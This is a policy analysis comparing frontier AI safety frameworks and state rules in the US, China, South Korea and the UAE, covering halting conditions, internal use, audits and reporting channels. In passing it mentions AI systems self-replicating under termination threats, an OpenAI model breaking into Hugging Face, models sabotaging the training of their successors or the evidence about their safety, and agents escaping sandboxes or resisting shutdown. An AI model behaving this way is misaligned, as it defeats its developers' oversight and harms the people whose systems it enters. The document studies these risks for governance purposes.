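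OpenAI's last revision of its framework removed the explicit mention of "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has yet identified, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The first version had treated them as a separate category of threat. The commentary argues that OpenAI's method is now to revise the framework once such a danger becomes known, and that this defeats the purpose of the category.

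The criticism is fair. If OpenAI deals with new dangers by revising its framework, it has no written policy for them until the next revision, so the time between reviews matters more than it seems.

### A non-US revision: the institute framework

The institute framework has no version 2.0. The "v2" label on the preprint of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's test report, refers only to the report's second upload. The laboratory submitted the report on 22 July 2025 and replaced it four days later, and both uploads are version 1.0 of the report.

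In April 2026, Shanghai AI Lab's website for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* listed "F1.5", the successor to version 1.0, as the current version and an incremental update. The label refers to a new test report, so the laboratory has updated its measurements but not the rules for using them.

Few company frameworks explain a revision as clearly as the laboratory does. It marks new and updated tests in colour and includes a change log, so readers can reconstruct the changes to the tests quite well. For example, it added 17 scenarios to its cyberattack tests and a self-replication test in which the model faces repeated threats of termination. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also gives four reasons for the update: more capable models, the spread of agents, newly identified types of risk, and the growing use of open models.

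The 2026 summary table gives no zones, so a reader can't tell whether the laboratory has changed its yellow-line and red-line thresholds. If the laboratory reports a model as safer next year, the model may have improved or the thresholds may have changed.

The framework's scope has also become less clear. In the test report, "frontier" risks are severe risks from general-purpose models. On its website, the laboratory instead uses the term "front-risk", defined as risks in the "primary, user-facing behavior" of AI systems. Taken literally, that definition would exclude a model that secretly copies itself to another machine, yet the website lists self-replication among its tests. The new term is probably careless wording, but the version history has no entry for it.

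Readers can follow what changed between versions of TC260's framework, but it is much harder to discover who asked for each change and who objected. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European organisations, reported that version 2.0 kept version 1.0's four-part structure of principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines. TC260 classified the risks more finely and introduced principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

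### Frameworks that have stayed the same

G42 has published no known revision of its framework since February 2025. It planned to set up its governance structures in the first six months, which ended in August 2025 if the period began with publication. In October, its Executive Council had apparently not yet done much work. The third phase, for continuous improvement, should have begun in February 2026. A revised framework would be good evidence that this phase had started.

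A threshold such as "helps a novice make a known biological weapon" doesn't go out of date, because it describes the same danger however good models become. The test scores, the list of safeguards and the levels a developer left for later do, because they depend on what models could do when the framework was written. The institute's test report cites an estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, models would be able to handle tasks about four times as long 14 months after a framework was published.

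OpenAI left the safeguards for its Critical level unwritten, and Astra reached that level sixteen months later. G42 may have longer to fill in its own level 4, since no public evidence suggests its models are close to that level. But it has published too few results for outsiders to tell whether they are.

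## Provisions found in US frameworks and missing elsewhere

Four provisions appear in several US frameworks and are often missing from the Chinese, Gulf and Korean ones. A halting condition requires a developer to stop when its safeguards aren't good enough. Rules for internal use cover models that only the company's staff can access. Outside testing or audits can catch mistakes that a company would overlook or keep quiet about. A protected reporting channel lets employees report a breach without risking their jobs.

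G42 has some version of all four provisions, so the gaps are mainly in Naver's framework and the Chinese documents. In the table, "not found" means the document or a separate policy may still contain the provision.

| Provision | G42 | Naver, 2024 text | Naver, Version 2.0 | Institute framework | Industry commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
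| Withhold release | Present | Partial | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Rules for internal use | Partial | Partial | Not found | Partial | Not found |
| Outside testing or audit | Present | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Staff reporting channel | Present | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

### Stopping training and withholding release

A developer can withhold a finished model from the public, or stop training a model before it is finished. Withholding a model prevents misuse by customers, but someone could still steal the weights, and the model could still cause harm inside the company. METR gives two reasons for also stopping development. Training a dangerous model is hazardous while its weights are poorly protected, and developers can detect and deal with some problems, such as a model that hides its real aims, only during training.

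Stopping training also sets a company back more than withholding a model does. A company that withholds a model can still use it to write code and help build the next one. If it stops training, it falls behind every competitor that continues.

Of the nine US-owned developers in METR's December 2025 list, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment. NVIDIA and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had conditions only for halting development. G42 had conditions for both, unlike four of the nine US developers.

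| Document | When the developer must withhold release | When it must stop training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Version 2.2 | It can't meet the deployment standard, even with temporary measures | It can't meet the security standard |
| OpenAI, Version 2 | The model is at High and safeguards don't reduce the risk enough | The model is at Critical and OpenAI hasn't specified safeguards |
| Google, version 3.0 | Reviewers find the safety case inadequate | The risk of further development isn't acceptable |
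| Meta, earlier framework | The model is high-risk | The model is at critical risk that Meta can't reduce |
| Microsoft | It can't reduce a risk enough | The same |
| xAI | The model exceeds limits on dangerous or dishonest answers | None |
| G42 | It can't reach the required deployment level | It can't reach the required security level |
| Naver, 2024 text | Safeguards haven't proved effective, or a special-purpose system needs guardrails | None |
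| Institute framework | The model is in the red zone | The model is in the red zone |
| Industry commitments | None | None |

Anthropic's Version 2.2 had the most detailed procedure. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any equally capable or stronger model until its security was good enough.

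G42's clause follows the same logic. If G42 can't reach the deployment level a model needs, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't reach the security level, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused". These responses suit the problems because poor filters matter only once people can use the model, while a thief could steal the weights before release.

In August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't yet rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused a significant number of workloads. In September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, at which Version 2 required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The August pause was a real sacrifice, but it was narrower than a halt to all further development. The clause also makes the halt easy to end, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate and only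 has to specify them.

### How US developers weakened these duties

Anthropic made the clearest retreat. Its first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

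Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to stay in line with them only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. The current text, Version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The Future of Life Institute's table was one version behind in June, because Version 3.3 had replaced 3.2 on 26 May.

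Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This is a reasonable account of a race, but it has two weaknesses. Anthropic gave up the pledge before keeping it had required any sacrifice, since it acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". And if every developer waits until it is confident that the others will stop, none will stop first. Anthropic proposes that third parties govern all frontier developers, but it cannot create such a system by itself.

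Even the recommendations for the industry don't directly call for a pause. Under them, a developer should make "a strong argument" at each capability threshold that its models won't cause a certain kind of catastrophe. A developer that couldn't do so would presumably have to stop, but the recommendations leave future regulators or auditors to decide which arguments are good enough.

In April 2026, after readers had asked for clearer language, Anthropic (2026) added a sentence saying it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, a freedom any company has. An outsider who learned that Anthropic was training a powerful model with inadequate security could have accused it of breaking its policy under Version 2.2, but could only say it had made a bad decision under Version 3.4.

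OpenAI retreated earlier and less obviously. The first version of its Preparedness Framework rated each model's risk after safeguards and set two fixed ceilings. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating was "medium" or lower (reproduced by METR), and could develop it further only if the rating was "high" or lower (2024 edition of METR's survey). Version 2 replaced these ceilings with a test of whether safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

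Google had made a weaker commitment to pausing. It wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that its response to a dangerous model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 3.0 instead lists examples of when the risk is acceptable enough to continue, including when Google's security matches what others apply to similar models.

Meta's earlier framework explicitly required it to stop development at the critical risk level, but allowed it to resume if it found other obstacles that would prevent the catastrophe. Meta has since replaced that framework.

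The Future of Life Institute reports that all four companies have weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and wrote that it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". They still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-, and OpenAI's the next highest, a C+. The grades cover more than halting conditions, and Anthropic's new reports and external reviews probably helped its grade.

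### Whether G42 or Naver now has the firmer text

G42's requirement to stop training is now worded more firmly than Anthropic's. G42 "must" pause, with no exception for what competitors do. G42's requirement is also harder to satisfy than OpenAI's, because G42 has to reach the required security level, while OpenAI only has to specify its safeguards. OpenAI's trigger is more precise, because OpenAI defines its Critical level in much more detail than G42 defines any of its thresholds.

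G42 can also stop a project before training begins. In its transparency report, G42 describes a risk assessment at the concept stage that goes to a review committee. If the committee finds the risk too high and the team can't reduce it, "the project does not proceed". None of the US halting clauses described above applies this early.

But G42's promise to pause is unlikely to constrain it soon. Its framework presumes that a G42 model is below a dangerous threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public tests than another organisation's model that evaluators have already found to be safely below it. A company well behind the frontier can clear most of its models this way, without in-depth testing, and may never need to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their halting conditions for models they expected to build, and both loosened them as those models got closer. G42 hasn't faced that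 pressure, so its firmer wording is weak evidence that it would stop.

G42's pause also applies only to "the model", which doesn't rule out avoiding the pause by starting a new training run under another name. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered any model of comparable or greater ability, so Anthropic couldn't have avoided its pause that way.

Naver's 2024 framework had a tentatively worded rule against deployment: "in theory", there might be special-purpose systems that need guardrails, and Naver should not deploy those. Directors could have enforced this rule, because the governance passage, which METR also reproduces, gives the final decision to Naver's board or its risk management committee. But the framework never required Naver to stop training. It therefore fell short of the Seoul Commitments, which Naver had signed a month earlier and under which companies agree, in the extreme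 case, not to develop a dangerous model at all. Version 2.0 omits even the rule on deployment.

The institute framework has the strictest halting condition of any current document, because a red-zone result leads to suspension regardless of what competitors do. No company is known to have adopted it.

### Models used only inside the company

A model can do damage before release, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face. Staff may give an internal model more access and fewer filters than a public one. The internal model may also help train its successor, which could then have the same fault.

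Anthropic now addresses this most directly. One of its capability thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, have access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of later models or the evidence about their safety. For more advanced research systems, it plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It recommends that the whole industry adopt internal usage rules that even a chief executive can't bypass.

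The other US frameworks are narrower in how they cover internal use. OpenAI's framework covers internal agents only if they are a substantial advance. Google's requires safeguards for some internal use, but only for AI research risks.

G42's deployment levels apply only to products it releases, but its security levels apply to a model from the start. G42 also keeps a register of every model it develops, beginning at the design stage. The company should therefore know which internal models exist and how well it protects them, but its framework does not limit what staff may use them for.

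Naver's quarterly tests for loss of control didn't depend on release, so they could have covered an unreleased system. The institute framework also applies to internal models, because developers who follow it suspend development in the red zone. Neither framework is known to have rules for staff who use a model that passes its tests.

### Testing and audit by outsiders

Outside testers examine a model, while auditors check whether the company followed its own rules. A company can pass an audit by carefully following weak rules, so an audit does not replace outside testing.

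OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's abilities only if it decides a release needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Its promise to have outsiders attack its safeguards has similar conditions. Since OpenAI judges whether the conditions are met, it could release a model without either kind of test and still comply with its framework.

In Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year of whether it had followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. The current policy adds external review of Risk Reports. Once its models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to have at least one reviewer who is expert, candid and disinterested. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers as a check against the company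 picking friendly ones.

When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance for the first year, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. That reason is plausible, but an outside auditor might have asked whether Anthropic should have hired more testers instead.

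These promises are far from universal in the United States. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up a way to audit its framework. Microsoft relies on an independent but internal audit team.

G42, by contrast, promises annual external governance audits, a commitment at least as strong as Anthropic's earlier one. It also mentions third-party red-teaming. The provision therefore counts as present, although there is no public evidence of a completed audit.

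### Channels for staff to report breaches

Outsiders can't see most breaches of a framework. An engineer may know that a team skipped a test or that executives overruled a warning, but is less likely to report it if the report goes to the executive responsible.

OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations and promises to track and investigate them. Staff can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. These summaries make the right to raise concerns more useful, because employees can't report that leadership ignored a warning they don't know about.

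Anthropic's earlier policy let staff notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026 it published a policy on reporting and retaliation with more reporting channels, including one for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Microsoft also offers anonymity and protection from retaliation.

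The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that Meta had undermined it in practice by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

G42 has a hotline, G42 Voice, which an outside company runs and which accepts anonymous reports from staff, partners and other outsiders. G42 also has a policy against retaliation. On paper, this is at least as good as most of the US channels. However, the hotline handles all ethics and compliance matters, so its value for frontier safety depends on whether the people who receive a report would recognise a missed biological test as serious. G42 describes these arrangements in its transparency report, and a coder who used only the web summary of its framework would miss them.

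### Why a provision is absent

Some provisions may be missing only because the document is short. Naver's 2024 framework has at most one page on governance, and the passage METR quotes from it lists three bodies and no reporting channel. Naver is a large listed company and may well have a general hotline that the framework doesn't mention. Similarly, G42's web summary leaves out the halting conditions in its full framework.

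A developer that trails the frontier has less need for some provisions. G42 can compare its models with others that evaluators have already cleared, which may explain why it has no rules for staff use of a dangerous internal model. The same reason could apply to a small US developer such as Magic, which made its full programme of dangerous-capability tests conditional on a score of 50% on a public coding test.

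Timing better explains the gap in G42's rules on internal use. G42 published its framework two days after Google published version 2.0 of its own, which required a review of safeguards before general release. Google extended this requirement to large-scale internal use seven months later, in version 3.0, and OpenAI's Version 2, which covers internal agents, appeared in April 2025. G42's text therefore resembled Google's on this point when G42 wrote it, but G42 has not updated it to match these later changes, as far as anyone can tell from public documents.

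Some provisions may be missing because the state already covers the matter, or because the developer expects it to. Naver replaced its own category of special-purpose systems with the high-impact areas in South Korea's AI law, and in the same revision removed its refusal to deploy certain systems. It may have thought the law made its own rule unnecessary, but it hasn't given a reason. The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance. A company that expects officials to tell it when to stop has little reason to write its own halting condition.

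Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also have no framework from which a provision could be missing. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at any of them and recommended that each "establish and publicize" a policy. The finding is strongest for Z.ai, the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey, much of which was about whistleblowing. Alibaba or DeepSeek could have an internal channel that outsiders don't know about.

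## Duties set by the state and duties set by the company

Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot from the public until its developer has passed a security assessment. California can't hold back a new model in this way, but it requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The Chinese assessment mainly checks for different dangers from the ones in frontier safety frameworks.

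### A chatbot release in China

The table shows the main rules that apply when a Chinese company releases its own model to the public as a chatbot. CAC stands for the Cyberspace Administration of China.

| Step | Rule | Authority | Legal force | Weapons, cyber or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare documents and test the model | GB/T 45654-2025, April 2025 | TC260 | Recommended standard | No test named |
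| Pass a security assessment and register | Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | CAC | Binding | No test named |
| Label the output | Labelling measures, September 2025 | CAC and other agencies | Binding | Not covered |
| Monitor the service and prepare for emergencies | Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | TC260 | Guidance | Some cyber incidents |
| Report serious incidents | Cybersecurity incident reporting measures, November 2025 | CAC | Binding | Cyber incidents, after they happen |

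The prefix of a Chinese standard shows its legal force. "GB" alone means mandatory, "GB/T" recommended, and "GB/Z" technical guidance.

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a company following GB/T 45654-2025 first documents that its training data and data labelling complied with the rules and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the service. It then tests the model for 31 risks, which cover content, discrimination, fair commercial practice, individual rights and reliability. The standard is only recommended, but it turns the binding Interim Measures into specific tests, so a company that ignored it would presumably need another way to satisfy the regulator.

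The Interim Measures make the assessment compulsory for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. To pass, the company must show that its model upholds core socialist values, doesn't discriminate, respects people's rights, and is transparent and reliable enough. Once the service is running, the company must also label AI-generated content, both visibly and within the file.

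Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary drivers. Zhang and colleagues similarly find that current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

In a February 2024 draft of its basic security requirements, TC260 told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues include none of these in their list of risk groups for the 2025 standard.

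Chinese regulators might not need a new law to require tests for dangerous capabilities. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, the speaker pointed out that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could plausibly ask developers to cover them in the self-assessments they already submit for registration. This small legal change would have a large practical effect because companies would have to test for the danger before launch.

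Cyber risks get more attention after a model is released. TC260's emergency response guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. The guidelines cover AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors, and recommend automatic monitoring of users' questions and the model's answers. But Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, found that they don't explicitly address frontier risks. It also judged that the October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law, which added language on AI risk, was mainly a policy signal and created no new binding duties for AI developers.

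The Interim Measures are also limited to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that only the company's own staff can use. If a Chinese developer's unreleased model broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the developer might have to report the incident, but these measures would not have required it to assess the model beforehand.

### New rules for agents

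China's rules for AI agents are the closest it has come to regulating loss of control. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over decisions.

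The article calls the document a "policy" in one place and "rules" in another, so an analyst should check the Chinese text before coding these duties as binding. The duties are also general. For example, the duty to improve detection doesn't specify a capability level at which a developer must add a safeguard or stop.

China is preparing a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which could be more important. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told reporters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard requires tests for agents that escape an isolated environment or resist shutdown, China would have a binding rule on a risk that most company frameworks treat as severe. One reason to expect such tests is that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass isolated environments and attack real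 systems outside.

### The status of TC260's framework

A company can release its chatbot without following TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, because the framework is guidance. The framework's influence comes from the standards and rules that later draw on it.

Version 2.0 introduced a system for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels:

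1. low
2. moderate
3. considerable
4. major
5. extremely serious.

An assessor sets the level according to the system's intelligence, its use and its number of users. "Level of intelligence" is the closest of these to a capability threshold. Because the other two factors also count, a modest model in a hospital network could receive a higher level than a much more capable model in a small research project. This is useful to a regulator who wants to know where a failure would hurt people, but less useful to a developer deciding whether to continue training.

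Version 3.0 keeps the same three factors. OhmyNews reports that it also has five levels and that more detailed rules for each industry will follow. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision. These have entry standards for different sectors and conditions for avoiding liability. TC260 describes the sandboxes as a way to leave room for mistakes and corrections, while authorities act promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival.

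In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng explained that version 3.0 isn't mandatory but that regulators can measure companies against it. He also expected companies that followed it to gain users' trust. A document of this kind can therefore put pressure on companies even though it is voluntary. But a company that falls short of it breaks no rule unless a law or binding standard contains the same duty.

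Some guidance has become binding quickly. Four months after releasing version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the labelling standards were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does with the comparable NIST framework. Geopolitechs gives a political explanation, which is that CAC has been cautious about issuing new hard law since its generative AI rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

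Other standards remain voluntary, including GB/T 45654-2025 and GB/Z 185-2026. The second concerns the identity of AI agents. A company might use it to track which agent took an action and with whose permission, but the "GB/Z" prefix marks it as guidance only.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology centre who works on version 3.0's subject matter, told the state broadcaster CCTV that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and testing of the strength of models' safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, said the intended arrangement combines company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This would be a sound structure, but its value depends on filling the gaps Wang described, because outside checkers can't confirm the results of tests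 that nobody has developed.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, already runs some of the tests that the compulsory assessment leaves out. In July 2025, it released results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the 15 high risk and most of the others medium risk, according to ChinAI.

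The tests covered models that write code. One concern in CAICT's report, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, was the "success rate for non-professionals in generating complete attack code". US companies ask a similar question about biological weapons when they assess how much a model helps someone without training. AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

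CAICT anonymized most of the results it reported, so readers can't tell which company made the two high-risk models. The published accounts also don't attach any consequence to a "high" rating, so a developer could receive one and keep the model on the market without breaking a promise or a rule. By contrast, under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level can't be released until its safeguards are good enough.

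CAICT published other results that were closer to the government's usual concerns. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to induce such output.

In February 2026, CAICT expanded its AI Safety Benchmark with version 2.0, which AI Safety in China described as the most comprehensive overhaul so far. A new "frontier safety" section covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Another tests models in particular settings, such as energy.

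These subjects overlap substantially with the risk lists in US frameworks, but participation in the benchmark is voluntary. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models, with tests planned for June and July and certificates to follow. A company that expects a bad result can stay away. The benchmark would become a control on releases if CAC required a result before registering a model.

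CAICT may also put less weight on loss of control than the new benchmark implies. In the earlier report, which appears to be its own, CAICT acknowledged that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. It is reasonable to study an unlikely danger before it becomes urgent, but the ranking suggests that regulators may not make these tests compulsory soon.

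### The draft AI laws

China doesn't have a national AI law, though one could settle which tests are compulsory. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 work plans both indicated that a law was coming, and scholars responded by writing drafts. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one, and Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led another. Both drafts include provisions relevant to frontier safety.

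The Academy's draft would require AI providers to assess the risks of their models before and during deployment, and to manage those risks through a system set up in advance. These duties resemble part of a company framework. But neither expert draft has legal force, so a coder shouldn't record their provisions as state rules.

Official plans later changed their wording, which led some observers to think the project had stalled. Zhang Linghan disagreed in two essays summarised by AI Safety in China, arguing that the approach was evolving towards changes across the legal system, such as updating the Road Traffic Safety Law, instead of a rush to pass a single AI law. As the lead author of a draft, she has an interest in saying the project is still active, but the revised Cybersecurity Law fits her account. Concordia AI discussed the expert drafts again in its newsletter in October 2026.

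Amending several laws would let China deal with AI in cars or hospitals without waiting for agreement on everything else. This approach may suit frontier risks less well, because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to one sector. For example, a model that nearly everyone uses as a customer service assistant might also be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

### The same release in California and New York

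Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a large US developer that wants to release a similar chatbot from California must already have published a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it will do when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. It must also follow that framework, but it doesn't have to pass a state assessment before the release.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size and type of harm. A single incident must be able to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must materially contribute to it in one of three ways:

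- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The law covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and must publish a framework. These figures determine which companies have duties, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities are dangerous.

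New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same text, according to Zhang and colleagues, but is stronger in places. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they will test for abilities that could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
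| Main duty | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework |
| Incident reports | Within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeated violations |

California allows 15 days to report less urgent critical incidents. New York's deadline is longer than California's for an immediate danger to life but shorter for most other incidents, so a developer that operates in both states will need to prepare for both deadlines.

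SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. China's Interim Measures have no equivalent duty because they apply only to services offered to the public.

Like the other two laws, Illinois's SB 315 generally requires companies to write their own frameworks. Its thresholds, deadlines and starting date may differ from California's, so analysts should check them in the final text. The president would have difficulty overriding these state laws alone. A December 2025 executive order tried to limit state AI regulation, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding such laws generally requires an act of Congress.

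The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty beyond these laws. A coder should treat a promise made under it like a promise in a company framework, and record it separately from statutory duties.

The weakness of the state laws is that a company writes the rules it must obey. Less than two months after SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the law didn't stop it. A developer that makes a significant change to the framework it publishes under SB 53 need only publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

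The laws are still valuable because California can now seek a penalty if a developer skips a test it promised in its framework. Previously, outsiders could only complain. But the laws also give cautious lawyers a reason to remove specific promises, since a vague framework is easier to comply with.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has two triggers for duties. The better-known one depends on how people use a system. It covers ten high-impact areas, including energy, healthcare, nuclear power, hiring, lending, transport and education. Naver adopted this classification in Version 2.0 of its framework.

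The second trigger is the computing power used in training. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. OhmyNews criticises the act for defining risk only by where people use AI. This criticism describes most of the law's practical effect but leaves out the compute threshold.

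South Korea and California use the same compute threshold, but in California it helps decide who must publish a framework, while in South Korea it directly triggers risk-management duties. The threshold doesn't measure danger, since a small model trained on specialised biological data could be dangerous and still fall far below it.

OhmyNews reported that the government had received only about ten requests to confirm whether a system was high-impact under the rules, and that the science ministry was revising its guidelines, with a target date of January 2027. Companies may be confident in their own classifications, or may prefer not to ask. With so few requests, there is little evidence yet of how officials would treat a general-purpose model such as Naver's.

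The act doesn't fill the gap that Naver created when it dropped loss of control from its framework. It would impose duties on Naver for severe risks only if Naver trained a system above the compute threshold. Below that threshold, a general chatbot outside the ten areas could become much more capable without either the act or Version 2.0 requiring a stronger safeguard.

### What binds G42

G42's strictest outside duties come from its access to American technology. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. The companies said a binding agreement to develop AI securely and responsibly, with assurances to the US and UAE governments, supported the deal. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

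The US export conditions have more force than G42's own framework. Breaking its promise to pause a dangerous model would damage G42's reputation, but if it broke an export condition, the US government could restrict its supply of chips. G42 would find that hard to survive commercially because it builds large data centres.

The conditions mainly protect the technology from diversion to other countries and unauthorised users. Their public descriptions don't include a level of biological or cyber ability at which G42 must stop training. The two sets of duties overlap in security, because controls on who can enter a data centre also help to protect the model weights inside it. They don't overlap much in testing, because checking where the chips are doesn't show what G42's newest model can do.

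The Microsoft agreement might go further, since it covers responsible development as well as security. But without the full terms, "responsible" is too broad to count as a frontier safety duty. The US conditions are therefore best classified as binding on security, and G42's capability thresholds as self-imposed.

### Whether state rules replace company frameworks in China

Some people defend Chinese companies' lack of frameworks by arguing that state regulation already serves the same purpose. This argument has some merit. A Chinese company can't decide on its own that its chatbot is ready for the public, and a regulator that can enforce tests for 31 kinds of risk has more practical power over releases than California does.

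Chinese authorities can also act quickly without a company framework. When the open-source agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, regulators moved to restrict it at state-owned companies and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. The AI Industry Alliance told organisations to monitor such agents in real time and shut down any that behaved abnormally.

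This response was impressive, but it came after OpenClaw had spread through technology companies and local governments. Acting after a system has spread may be acceptable when the harm is deleted emails, but it would be too late for a model whose weights anyone could download and use to plan a biological attack.

The argument that state rules make company frameworks unnecessary is weakest for the period before a model is released. In an interview that ChinAI recommended, Zhang Linghan said that China's frontier AI rules don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Researchers therefore need to know which results should worry them and what to do next, and a company framework would specify both.

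Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. Axios reported that the company planned to spend two weeks testing and strengthening its safety controls. Z.ai presented the delay as its own decision. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither the Interim Measures nor GB/T 45654-2025 sets a level of hacking ability that would have required the delay or determined its length.

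Publishing risk results is also uncommon. In a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any. Companies may still run tests and share the results privately with officials. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. Private reporting could be enough for the state, but it leaves foreign governments, customers and researchers with no way to judge the results.

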